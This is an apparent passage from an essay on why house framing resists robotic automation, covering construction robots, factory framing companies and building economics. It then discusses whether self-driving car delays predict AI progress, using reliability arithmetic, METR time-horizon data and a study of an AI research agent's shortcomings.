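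Timber framing has few of these advantages. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) notes that most construction robots do one job, while human workers use many tools and perform many actions. It cites an older list that divides construction work into 12 basic tasks. An excavator mainly digs and a layout printer mainly measures and marks, but a crew framing a single wall has to plan, measure, cut, position, connect and inspect. Automating only the nailing would leave a person to sort the boards, hold them straight and put them where the machine could reach them.

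### Can learned manipulation do the rest?

If one robot could learn many tasks, builders would not need a separate machine for each. Companies are now training large models on recordings of people and robots handling objects, much as driving companies train end-to-end models on recorded trips. Some of these models start from vision-language models, so they may be able to recognize a stud or a hammer before they are trained to handle one.

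*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 review for the research organization Epoch AI, distinguished what robots could do in laboratory demonstrations, in pilots and in commercial use. Robots that pick up varied items in warehouses were in commercial use, with reliability above 99%. Assembling a piece of IKEA furniture, the reviewed task closest to framing, was still at the "early research stage".

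The best furniture robot they found, built at Berkeley, could position planks for a simple shelf. But it handled only one type of plank, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to hold. IKEA planks are also straight and come with holes in the right places.

Rivière and Denain found that few demonstrations tested whether a robot could transfer its skill to new objects or places. A warehouse robot can work without much of this ability because the owner can arrange the building around it. A building site keeps changing, so a robot trained on one wall has to handle different boards and surroundings at the next.

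Some newer trials do test transfer. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published a test in which its humanoids had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. They completed the whole task in 56% of attempts, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior did so in 9%. The table compares this with other results.

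| Robot or model | Task | Success rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial warehouse robots | Picking up and moving items | Over 99% | Paid work |
| Figure humanoid | Sorting packages | About 95% | One-hour demonstration |
| Figure humanoids | Complete household tasks | 56% | 30 unfamiliar homes |
| Physical Intelligence robots | A set of difficult tasks, such as using a key | About 52% | Demonstrations |

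The 56% success rate is for complete household tasks, which consist of many operations, so it isn't directly comparable to the 99% in the framing example. If making a bed takes 20 operations and any failure ruins the trial, each operation succeeds about 97% of the time, since 0.97^20 is about 0.54. A framing robot with that rate per operation would need roughly 50 hours of repairs per house. If the task takes 100 operations, the rate for each is about 99.4%, which would mean about 10 hours of repairs.

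These robots may therefore be closer to useful reliability than their scores suggest. But their tasks are physically much easier than framing. A towel offers little resistance, and a bed can be made slightly crooked without affecting the next one.

Tests of construction robots have so far been much smaller. *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to pick up and install a panel. With little training, the model picked up the panel in 60% of attempts in one scene and 100% in another. This shows that a model can learn part of a task quickly, but results from two prepared scenes are weak evidence of how it would perform on a muddy site.

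Speed is also a problem. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, but argued that robots can make up for this by working longer. In 20 hours, a robot would do what a person does in two to almost seven hours. That might be enough in a warehouse, but a robot can't use a nail gun all night on a residential street because of the noise.

Humanoid robots have reached building sites, but they are not doing construction work. *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (Quirke, 2026) describes a field trial at a Tokyo project that will include Japan's tallest building. The robot walks a preset route at one meter per second and inspects the site with a camera. Shimizu says its robots will learn to paint from human workers. Walking through a site is useful progress on mobility, but inspection avoids nearly all the problems of applying force and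 fitting parts together. The British contractor McLaren also plans to put four-legged robots on its sites, according to *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites* (Stanton, 2026).

The London company All3 is trying to assemble buildings with four-legged robots. The Infinite Loop's *AI is moving onto the construction site* (2026), written for the computing company Nebius, reports that the robots are still training in a laboratory. Their first commercial test is due in early 2027, at a housing project in Koblenz, Germany. All3 says its buildings could cost up to 30% less and take up to half as long to build, but it has not yet shown this on a site.

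All3's software designs each building around what present robots can do, so the robots don't have to handle every building an architect might draw. Automated factories make the parts. The robots on site would have to fit these prepared pieces together, and nobody there would have to sort through warped boards.

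## House framing in factories, and whether the obstacle is the site, the robot or the money

A robot that frames walls in a factory, for trucks to deliver, avoids most of what makes framing hard for it on a building site, such as mud, wind and other trades. Companies were prefabricating houses this way long before robots could learn, yet American crews still frame most houses on site. Framing factories are therefore a good test of whether builders have automated so little because of the disorder of the site, the limits of robots, or the economics of building.

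### From a digital plan to a finished wall

Suppose a robotic line is making the same 16-foot wall that the crew framed on a floor deck. Software divides the house's digital plan into panels small enough for a truck. It then lists the length and position of every piece of wood in each panel and works out how to cut the pieces from standard boards with little waste. If the wall needs three 32-inch pieces under a window, they add up to exactly 8 feet, but an 8-foot board yields only two because each saw cut turns about 1/8 inch of wood into dust. The software then looks for a slightly shorter piece needed elsewhere in the house that can be cut from the remainder.

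An automatic saw cuts the pieces for the frame. A robot arm picks up each stud, a camera checks how the stud sits in the gripper, and the arm places it between the plates on a steel table. Clamps hold the frame square while another tool drives the nails. The line then fastens sheathing over the frame and cuts out the window opening. Cameras compare the result with the plan so a worker can fix a missing nail before the wall leaves the factory. The panels go onto the truck in reverse order, so the first one the site crew needs is on top. Factories differ in how many of these steps they leave to people.

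Promise Robotics, a Canadian company, fits off-the-shelf robots with its own tools and software. According to Scott (2026), in *Promise Robotics strikes deal to supply largest US homebuilder DR Horton*, the company's software turns a builder's existing design into a production plan and instructions for the robots.

The table shows which kinds of variation a factory removes.

| Source of variation | On site | In a factory |
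|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | Changes with every move | Fixed, because the robot is bolted down |
| Weather and light | Change by the hour | Controlled |
| People and other trades | Can enter the work area at any time | Kept out by fences and gates |
| Warped boards | Need sorting and straightening | Still arrive, but strong clamps can straighten many of them |
| House designs | Differ from lot to lot | Still differ |
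| Gaps in the plans | A carpenter fills them on the spot | Someone has to fill them before the saw starts |

A clamp on a steel table can easily straighten a crooked stud, which many mobile arms can't do. Gaps in the plans are harder to deal with. Brian Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, notes that subcontractors often work from drawings that may not fully define a building, and rely on experience and informal standards for the rest. Potter is an engineer who writes about the building industry and once worked for Katerra, which tried to move construction into factories.

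### Homes sold and homes built

Promise has sold many more homes than it has built. In October 2026 its chief executive, Ramtin Attar, told Scott that it had completed over 200 builds for several homebuilders and that people were living in them. It had contracts for just over 2,500 homes. About half are for D.R. Horton, the largest American homebuilder, under a multi-year agreement for more than 1,250 houses around Phoenix, most of them single-story. The Phoenix factory that will make their parts should start production in early 2027.

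Promise's two existing factories, in Calgary and near Edmonton, seem to have produced far less than planned. Invest Alberta (2025) put the Calgary plant's capacity at up to a million square feet of housing a year when the plant opened in February 2025. At 2,000 square feet each, 200 homes would total 400,000 square feet, less than half of that plant's planned output for one year alone. The comparison is rough because a "build" may contain more than one home.

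The Phoenix factory will have 16,000 square feet, compared with 60,000 in Calgary. If it produced as much housing per square foot as Calgary's planned maximum, it would make about 130 homes a year, and the 1,250-home D.R. Horton contract would take more than nine years. Promise will therefore have to use the space much more intensively or expand. It raised C$40 million in November to add capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Promise Robotics raises C$40M for robot factories that build homes*). The contract is a modest trial for D.R. Horton, equal to about 1.5% of the 84,863 homes it sold in its 2025 financial year.

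Reframe Systems, an American company, had completed 10 homes by August 2026. HUD User's *Reframe Systems Scales Housing Production With Robotics-Powered Microfactories* (2026), an article from the US housing department, describes small factories where people and robots each do particular stages of the work. Ten homes are enough to show that the process works, but too few to show what it would cost at scale.

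Another company, Cosmic Buildings, brings its factory to the building lot. Metropolis' *How Robotic Homebuilding Is Accelerating the Pacific Palisades Rebuild* (2026) describes the company's robot arm cutting, drilling and nailing wooden panels under a white tent in a part of Los Angeles that burned in 2025. The tent keeps rain and workers from other trades away from the robot, and the finished panels travel only a few yards.

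People still do most of the work on a house whose frame comes from a factory. Promise's robots can make the walls, floors, stairs and roof. On site, crews dig and pour the foundation, then lift the panels into place, brace them and join them. If the foundation is an inch out of square, someone has to decide where to make up the difference. Plumbers, electricians and drywall installers then take over. Builder's *Canadian Robots Target U.S. Housing* reports that crews do this later work, including the carpeting, in the traditional way.

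### Is the site to blame?

BuiltWorlds' *Construction's Roadblocks to Robotics* found that over two-thirds of the firms using construction robots were still piloting or testing them. It attributes this partly to the disorder of building sites. Manufacturers became efficient largely by repeating the same operations. Potter points out that builders can seldom do exactly that, because lots differ in size, slope and the location of utility connections.

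Disorder on site doesn't seem to be the whole obstacle, because moving the work indoors hasn't clearly made houses much cheaper. Sweden has come closest to doing this, and its factories reportedly make more than 80% of the country's single-family homes. In *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, Potter finds little evidence that this has raised productivity or cut the cost of those homes. He thinks the evidence of savings is somewhat better for apartment buildings, though he isn't confident of it.

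American history supports the same conclusion. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) found that homes built per construction worker were flat from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell sharply. Building sites were no tidier in 1950 than in 1930 or 1990, so disorder can't explain the rise or the fall.

The fall in homes built per worker may overstate the loss of efficiency. Potter points out that new houses grew from about 1,500 to over 2,500 square feet during the past century, and that renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970. Both changes reduce the number of homes per worker even if workers are just as efficient. But neither explains why output rose so fast after the war.

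A framing factory removes only part of the disorder. Work on the foundation, pipes and wiring still happens outdoors, where a robot would face the same problems as before. People who blame the site can fairly point to those trades, but their argument does not explain why so few builders buy factory-made walls.

### Are robots too limited?

Bricklaying is the strongest case for treating the robot as the obstacle. In *Where Are the Robotic Bricklayers?*, Potter traces mechanical bricklayers back to the early 1900s. A 1967 machine called the Motor Mason differed little from those first attempts, and none of them succeeded commercially. From the late 1980s, engineers built robot arms with sensors that could locate a brick, pick it up and place it deliberately. A century of effort has produced mostly demonstrations, even though bricks are so uniform that laying them looks like an ideal job for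 a machine.

Framing a house in a factory requires much less of a robot than framing it on site. When every stud arrives at the same spot on a table, a conventional machine can nail it without learning anything, and factories used such machines long before today's learned models. The limits of robots therefore did not prevent automated framing, but most American builders did without it.

Factories can save money without advanced robots. In *On Yglesias on Manufactured Homes*, Potter calculates that manufactured homes, the factory-built kind often called mobile homes, cost about $88 per square foot in 2022, compared with $168 for houses built on site. Manufactured homes are usually simpler, so the gap overstates the savings from factory production. Even so, Potter calls them one of the few reliable ways to reduce the cost of building a home. Factories made only 112,000 that year. The remedies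 he discusses are looser zoning, easier financing and an end to the federal requirement for a steel chassis, and better robots would not help with any of them.

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) examines whether construction had bought too little equipment. The industry's capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. Yet value added, which is what the industry earns beyond the cost of its materials, was about 40% lower per worker in 2020 than in 1970 after adjusting for prices.

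The official price index for construction rose 5.47% a year after 1970, compared with 3.37% for the economy as a whole. If the general index is the right one for that adjustment, most of the decline disappears. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted houses. Between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, the number of single-family homes completed per worker fell from 2.63 to 2.35 a year. Because the homes were getting bigger, floor area per worker rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate at which labor productivity grew in the whole economy. By Potter's figures, building 100 square feet of house took 85 hours of work in 1962 and takes about 86.5 now.

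The strongest argument for better robots is that they could handle variety. Older machines suit long runs of identical panels, and a builder whose houses all differ loses much of the benefit while staff prepare new instructions. If software can turn any existing design into robot instructions at little cost, a factory no longer needs to build identical houses. Promise is betting on this. The bet is plausible, but the company's results so far can't confirm it because it has not published what it spends to make a frame.

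### Does it pay?

A framing factory can save only part of the cost of framing, which is only part of the price of a house. Potter puts construction at around 60% of the price of a new home and labor at about half of that, so labor is about 30% of the price, or $120,000 on a $400,000 house. If framing accounts for a fifth of the labor (an invented figure), a factory that halves the framing labor saves $12,000.

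Suppose the factory also has fixed costs of $3 million a year. If it frames 300 houses a year, that comes to $10,000 per house and leaves $2,000 of the saving to pay for trucks, cranes and profit. If a slump halves the orders, the fixed cost rises to $20,000 per house, and the factory loses money on every one. A builder who hires framing crews by the job can stop hiring them when orders fall. A slump is a realistic danger, since homebuilding collapsed in the Great Recession and declined again after a peak in 2022, according to HUD User.

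Transport costs add to the problem. The lumber and sheathing in a plain 16-foot wall would take up about 10 cubic feet if packed solid, but the assembled wall takes up about 42 because it is mostly air. Panels also need extra structure to withstand the trip and connectors to join them on arrival. Potter estimates that a factory can serve customers within about a day's drive. This is why dozens of factories make manufactured homes for small local markets, while car plants ship to a whole continent.

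The market within that distance is also split among many firms. Ahluwalia (2022) found that the 100 largest builders sell about half of new American single-family homes, up from just over a third two decades earlier. *(Lack of) Economies of Scale in Home Building* (2026), a summary of Potter's recent work, puts the share of the five largest below 25%. D'Amico and colleagues blame local land-use rules for keeping projects small, which keeps builders small and gives them less reason to invest in new methods. Building rules are also local. The United States has about 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, and some states still use building codes from 2012 or 2015.

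Builders gain little from being bigger because they have few fixed costs to spread over more houses. Materials and labor make up 97% of the cost of building a home, and a builder has to buy both again for every house. Lumber and drywall already come from efficient factories and are among the cheapest manufactured goods by weight.

Hand framing could also be much faster than it usually is. *Rapid Construction Techniques* describes a competition, filmed in the early 1980s, in which workers put up a standard house that met the building code in under three hours, without prefabricated parts. The teams had spent months planning the build, and for ordinary builders, planning and coordination on that scale would cost more than the time saved is worth.

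A builder also takes a risk by trying something new. Donnelly's *Construction is right-skewed and fat tailed* summarizes Potter's argument that projects run over budget far more often than under, sometimes by huge amounts. A new framing method might save 3%, but it might also fail and delay every later trade. BuiltWorlds notes that contractors usually judge a robot's return on a single project, so a machine that pays for itself over ten projects looks like a loss.

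Goolsbee and Syverson found another sign that efficiency earns builders little. States with more productive construction industries did not gain a larger share of national construction over time, and if anything lost some. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because houses have to stand where people want to live, so an efficient builder in one state can't easily take customers from an inefficient one far away.

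The economic explanation has to account for successes as well as failures. Factory-made roof trusses and windows are standard in American houses. Pro Builder's *Will Home Building Finally Evolve?* describes a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which found that prefabricated components had spread, with some savings, while whole prefabricated homes remained rare. This makes economic sense because trusses and windows stack tightly on a truck and replace slow, skilled work, while most of the space a finished room takes up on a truck is empty.

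Sweden is harder to explain, because its factories overcame the costs of transport and fluctuating demand well enough to dominate the market, yet did not make houses noticeably cheaper. The most likely reason is that a factory saves on a small part of the total cost, and other costs offset much of that saving.

### Katerra's two billion dollars

Katerra tried to overcome these problems by being very large. Founded in California in 2015, it raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank. It planned to design buildings, make the parts and assemble them itself, so that no subcontractor could hold up a new method. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

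Potter's account of working at Katerra, quoted in *Lessons from Brian Potter*, supports part of the economic explanation. He writes that "making the numbers work requires maximizing your factory's production volume", so a company has to keep finding projects to fill its plants. But he also describes products that spent months or years in design without anyone building a prototype. Katerra invested heavily in cross-laminated timber, thick panels of glued boards, and then found it difficult to change course.

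These were management failures that a better-run company might have avoided, so the bankruptcy does not prove that factory building can't be profitable. But it is evidence that the industry lacked more than money and ambition.

Promise's plan avoids some of Katerra's risks. It builds small factories near its customers, works from their existing designs, and lets several builders share a plant and pay only for what the plant produces. Sharing helps if one builder has a bad year, but much less in a general slump, when all the builders in Phoenix would cut their orders together and Promise would still have to pay for the plant.

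Economics explains the record better than the site or the robots do, but it depends partly on both. Hand framing is cheap only in comparison with the machines now available. Potter grants that inexpensive robots able to automate much of construction could, in theory, greatly improve productivity. A cheap robot that could frame a house on the lot would avoid most of the transport cost and the need to keep a factory busy. The obstacle today is that no machine, indoors or out, improves on a framing crew by enough to justify the trouble of switching.

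Even a large saving on framing would have a limited effect on what buyers pay. In *Faster Permits and Robot Factories Help*, a developer's comment on the D.R. Horton deal, Kaufman (2026) argues that the main limit on cheap new homes is the supply of land that builders can afford and have permission to use.

### A factory compared with a limited driving area

Waymo and Promise both fit the surroundings to the machine. Waymo limits where and when its cars drive (their operational design domain), and Promise chooses the floor, the lighting and the grade of lumber in its factory.

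The factory's limits are much stricter than those of Waymo's driving area, because Promise decides what enters the building. Waymo decides which streets its cars use, but anyone may use those streets, and a road crew can close a lane at any hour. Every closed lane that a Waymo entered in 2026 was on a road the company had chosen to include. Waymo can avoid snow by not operating in places like Minneapolis, but it can't keep police officers or school buses off the streets it serves.

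A taxi company can't move its work indoors the way a builder can. The nearest equivalent would be to close the road to everyone else, as railways do. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, on tracks that keep out cars and pedestrians. That solution works only where a city will pay for a separate track, and it takes people to stations instead of to their doors.

The builder controls conditions in the factory, but the panels still have to go to a site that is as disorderly as ever. People take over there and can work at their own pace, because a wall panel can stay on the truck until morning. A driverless taxi carries its passengers through an open environment for the whole trip, and if it meets something it can't handle, it may block traffic while it waits for help.

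The factory also has a commercial advantage over a self-driving taxi limited to Phoenix, because its walls can go to any lot within a day's drive, including places where no robot could work.

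## Whether the delay in driving predicts the pace of other automation

People who forecast when AI will take over programming and scientific research often argue from self-driving cars, though that work has little in common with driving a taxi. Some expect the same long wait between a good demonstration and a dependable product in every field. Others think driving has features that most work lacks. Both sides have forecast specific dates, some of which have passed.

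### Driving as a lower bound

In 2019, Brooks used driving to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was far away. AGI usually means a machine with human-level ability in every field, so it should be able to drive, as most adults can. It therefore can't come before machines that drive wherever people do, though a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had just said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long. He had guessed 2200 as the date for AGI in a book by Martin Ford, whose 18 respondents gave an average guess of 2099.

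The definition settles the order of events but not the date. Urmson was estimating how long self-driving cars would take to spread. A reader reminded Brooks that Urmson also expected tens of thousands of these cars within about five years, a number the United States has still not reached. Any such estimate also depends on engineers continuing to build special-purpose driving software. If someone built AGI in 2035, it could soon learn to drive, and both would arrive well before 2049, the start of Urmson's range. The delay shows that driving is hard for present methods, but it is much weaker evidence about how far away AGI is.

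Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that driving is one of the easier tasks. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving their surroundings and reacting quickly, so they barely notice the difficulty. Engineering and science feel hard to people, but they might be no harder than driving for a machine. A system that did brilliant research and drove badly would not be AGI by Brooks's definition, but it could change the world about as much as AGI would.

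### From cars to code

Karpathy applies his march of nines to software as well as driving, arguing that each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work. A hobby program can fail harmlessly, but he told Patel that a mistake in a production system can open a security hole and expose hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. He called the possible damage "almost unbounded". He also thinks software is in some ways harder than driving, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

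Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, which is about 13,300 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour. A thousand copies of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself, would together work that many hours in less than a day. If the agents were as reliable per hour as a human driver, they would together make a serious mistake nearly twice a day.

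Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* gives another reason to expect delays elsewhere. People discover the full size of some problems only as they solve the early parts. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can encounter windblown trash, and it has to handle trash before it can drive enough miles to encounter fire crews. Estimates of the remaining work therefore grow as developers make progress. The essay predicts the same pattern for AGI.

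In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee compared the mood of the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May of that year, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Lee was excited because he believed large-scale service was about to begin. More than eight years later, Waymo's fleet is less than a tenth of that size. If AI had followed the same course, 2025 and 2026 would have brought disappointment, as 2019 and 2020 did for driverless cars.

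### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% that April, at 50% to 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. He lost, and when the deadline came he thought only Phoenix might meet the standard and San Francisco was close.

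His account suggests that not everyone in the industry was carried away by optimism. Three of the people who thought his odds were too high worked on self-driving cars, and they called his forecast crazy. The executives who promised cars by 2020 were apparently more confident than many of their engineers. Investors didn't have to share that confidence, since a modest chance of an enormous market can justify a large bet.

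Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A single failure can't settle whether he was right. Suppose someone in 2016 had found a 60% forecast and a 10% forecast equally credible. The service's failure to arrive was 2.25 times as likely under the lower forecast (90% against 40%), so that person's confidence in the lower forecast should have risen from 50% to 69%, which is a real but small shift for an event that people cite so often.

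In 2023, Christiano told a reader that he would take the same bet for July 2028. He gave a median estimate of about 2.5 years, or around January 2026, for a service open to the public in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo began carrying riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, 2026, bringing its service to ten metropolitan areas, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that Waymo was already providing more than 400,000 trips a week in the six older areas.

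The forecast was either one month late or several, depending on which cities count and whether invitation-only service counts. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but San Diego and Denver are, and Waymo had opened in both by early September. The four cities added in February also began with invited riders only. In Dallas, Waymo served nearly 150,000 invited riders before it let anyone with the app hail a car. The forecast was good by any of these measures, though Christiano claimed no special knowledge and changed it from 2 years to 2.5 within a minute of posting it.

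Some of his original bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. His median forecast for that was 3.5 years, or around January 2027. Several of Waymo's service areas cover only about 50 square miles, so it will probably happen later than he forecast.

The ten-city service took just under ten years from April 2016, about 36% longer than the bet allowed. In 2023 Christiano put a 30% chance on transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. Losing the bets had made him somewhat more cautious about that forecast. But he noted that people who worked on self-driving cars had thought 30% by 2023 was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low.

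### Why driving may be a special case

Christiano thinks people overgeneralize from driving when they conclude that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the skill lies in never failing during the rare dangerous ones. Few jobs are like that. Programmers, for example, write tests and reread their code, and don't have to make thousands of snap judgments they can never revisit. In many jobs, an exceptional moment is mainly a chance to do something valuable.

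Patel raised two more differences in his interview with Karpathy. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model it can use, but an accountant's software can take a minute to produce an answer. A driverless taxi company also has to buy another car to serve more customers at once, while an AI company can run another copy of its model at a far lower cost.

Karpathy agreed about capital and said that working with bits is "a million times easier" than anything physical. He thought time might still matter, since millions of users would need a great deal of computing power. He also expected other industries to face the legal, insurance and social problems that driverless cars faced. People have disabled those cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for office software.

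### What checking is worth

Suppose a job has 100 steps, a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the machine catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

Such a check is worth exactly one nine. By Karpathy's recollection, each nine took his team at Tesla roughly two years. A good set of software tests can add one in an afternoon, provided that the tests catch the right mistakes. Longer jobs need better checking:

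| Steps in the job | No checking | Catches and fixes 90% of mistakes | Catches and fixes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

The general formula is:

P = (1 − q(1 − cr))^n

Here n is the number of steps, q is the chance of a mistake at each step, c is the share of mistakes the check catches, and r is the share of those the machine can repair. Detecting mistakes is useless if r is zero. With c at 90% and r at 50%, the 100-step job succeeds 58% of the time.

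Some mistakes escape every check. An agent that misunderstands what a customer wants will write the wrong program, then write tests that the wrong program passes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and 5% of those mistakes are of this kind, a 1,000-step job has a 61% chance of success even when every other mistake is caught and fixed.

A car can check a path before following it, as Waymo's separate safety program does, but the check has to finish in time and the car can't undo a collision. A computer searching for a mathematical proof has no such deadline and can discard failed attempts without harm. If each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, and a proof checker can recognize a correct proof, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

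Real attempts are not fully independent. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Trying again could help only with the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI agents fail about one attempt in three. With independent failures and a reliable check, three tries would succeed 96% of the time, but METR's example suggests that the real gain would be much smaller.

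The cost of an error determines how much checking a job needs. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 per task. If each mistake costs $20 of a programmer's time, the agent pays for itself however often it fails. If a mistake leaks customer records and costs $100 million, the agent has to make fewer than one such mistake in two million tasks, which is more than six nines of reliability. Karpathy is right about software whose mistakes can be that expensive.

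But a software company can limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it to 1% of its customers first. If the new code can reach only their records, the worst leak costs about $1 million, and the company can tolerate one such leak in 20,000 tasks. This works only if someone notices the problem before the full release. Waymo can also release software gradually, but each car that gets the new version can still kill someone.

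### Four kinds of work compared

The table scores driving, the two kinds of house framing and software from 1 (easy for a machine) to 3 (hard) on the features that divide the two sides. The scores are rough judgments. Software gets a range because a prototype and a hospital's records system differ so much.

| Feature | Driving | Framing on site | Framing in a factory | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
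| Cost of an uncaught error | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Difficulty of checking and redoing work | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| How often something new comes up | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Need to react quickly | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of changing the setting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 5 | 6 to 9 |

Driving scores highest because its errors can kill, nobody can undo them, and the car often has less than a second to act. A framing robot can nearly always stop, and a carpenter can pull out its bad nails. The robot faces more unfamiliar situations than a car does, since every board and every lot is different, while most miles of road are ordinary. Waymo can choose its streets and a builder can put a tent over a lot, so neither driving nor framing gets a 3 for the setting. A programmer can control the setting more fully by copying a whole system and letting an agent break the copy.

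Warehouse robots show how much the setting can matter. Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of candy. According to Rivière and Denain, it works from a fixed position in an area without people and calls for help in the rare cases it can't handle.

Cars drove themselves before robots framed houses on site, although these features alone would predict the reverse. The features measure how much reliability a job needs but leave out how hard its physical movements are. They also leave out cost. Factory framing gets the lowest possible score, and machines could do much of it decades ago, but most American builders still hire crews because a factory saves them too little. A low score means that reliability probably won't delay automation for long, but dexterity or cost still can.

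### How fast other fields have moved

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to several fields, including driving. For Tesla's supervised system, it counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success at an hour-long task.

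| Field | Time for the horizon to double | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | About 3 months | 256 times |
| Software and research tasks | About 4 months | 64 times |
| Tesla's supervised driving | About 20 months | 2.3 times |

AI agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

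These numbers support the view that driving is unusually slow, but they have a serious weakness because the driving data came from owners on real roads, while all the other data came from benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing tests with real life, and would shrink if METR could measure real programming jobs in the same way. The driving data are also weak because owners may use the system only where they expect it to work, and METR notes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

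Software progress looks less exceptional when time horizons are converted into nines of reliability. In METR's typical fit, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Adding a nine, or cutting those odds tenfold on tasks of a fixed length, therefore takes about 3.8 doublings of the horizon. At four to seven months per doubling, each nine takes 15 to 27 months. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla's progress implies 20 to 30 months per nine, while METR's Tesla data imply a much slower 5.5 years.

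Software may thus be going through its own march of nines, at about the pace Karpathy remembers. Unlike a self-driving car, though, a coding agent can be useful long before it is highly reliable, because people can check what it produces.

Quoting only the headline horizon, which is measured at 50% success, hides how much shorter the horizon is at higher reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the same curve holds at higher reliability, the model's 99% horizon was under five minutes. METR has not measured the 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

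AI has advanced fastest of all in mathematics, where forecasters underestimated progress instead of overestimating it as they had with driving. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

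Progress in mathematics has been fast, as the checking argument predicts. A failed proof wastes only computing time, no step has to be done quickly, and a computer can check the final answer. That progress also counts against Lee's comparison with 2018, at least in fields where success is easy to check.

### Research that no program can grade

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can verify and on open-ended ones. Much of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which all three helped to write. That study gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit to run experiments for each question. The researchers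 who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterward. It also used less than half its budget.

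The agent sent drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds, and they identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agent usually responded by adding caveats to its results instead of running a better experiment. In the formula for checking, c was fairly high but r was close to zero. Driving has a different problem, because the car often has no second chance.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and his co-authors repeated one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models now have successors, so the study's main result may soon be out of date, but it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks and score much lower when people judge their work as a whole.

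Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much people helped in such tests, as they do with remote assistance for driverless cars. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveyed earlier trials of AI on long, realistic tasks. Nearly all lacked at least one basic element, such as a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of costs.

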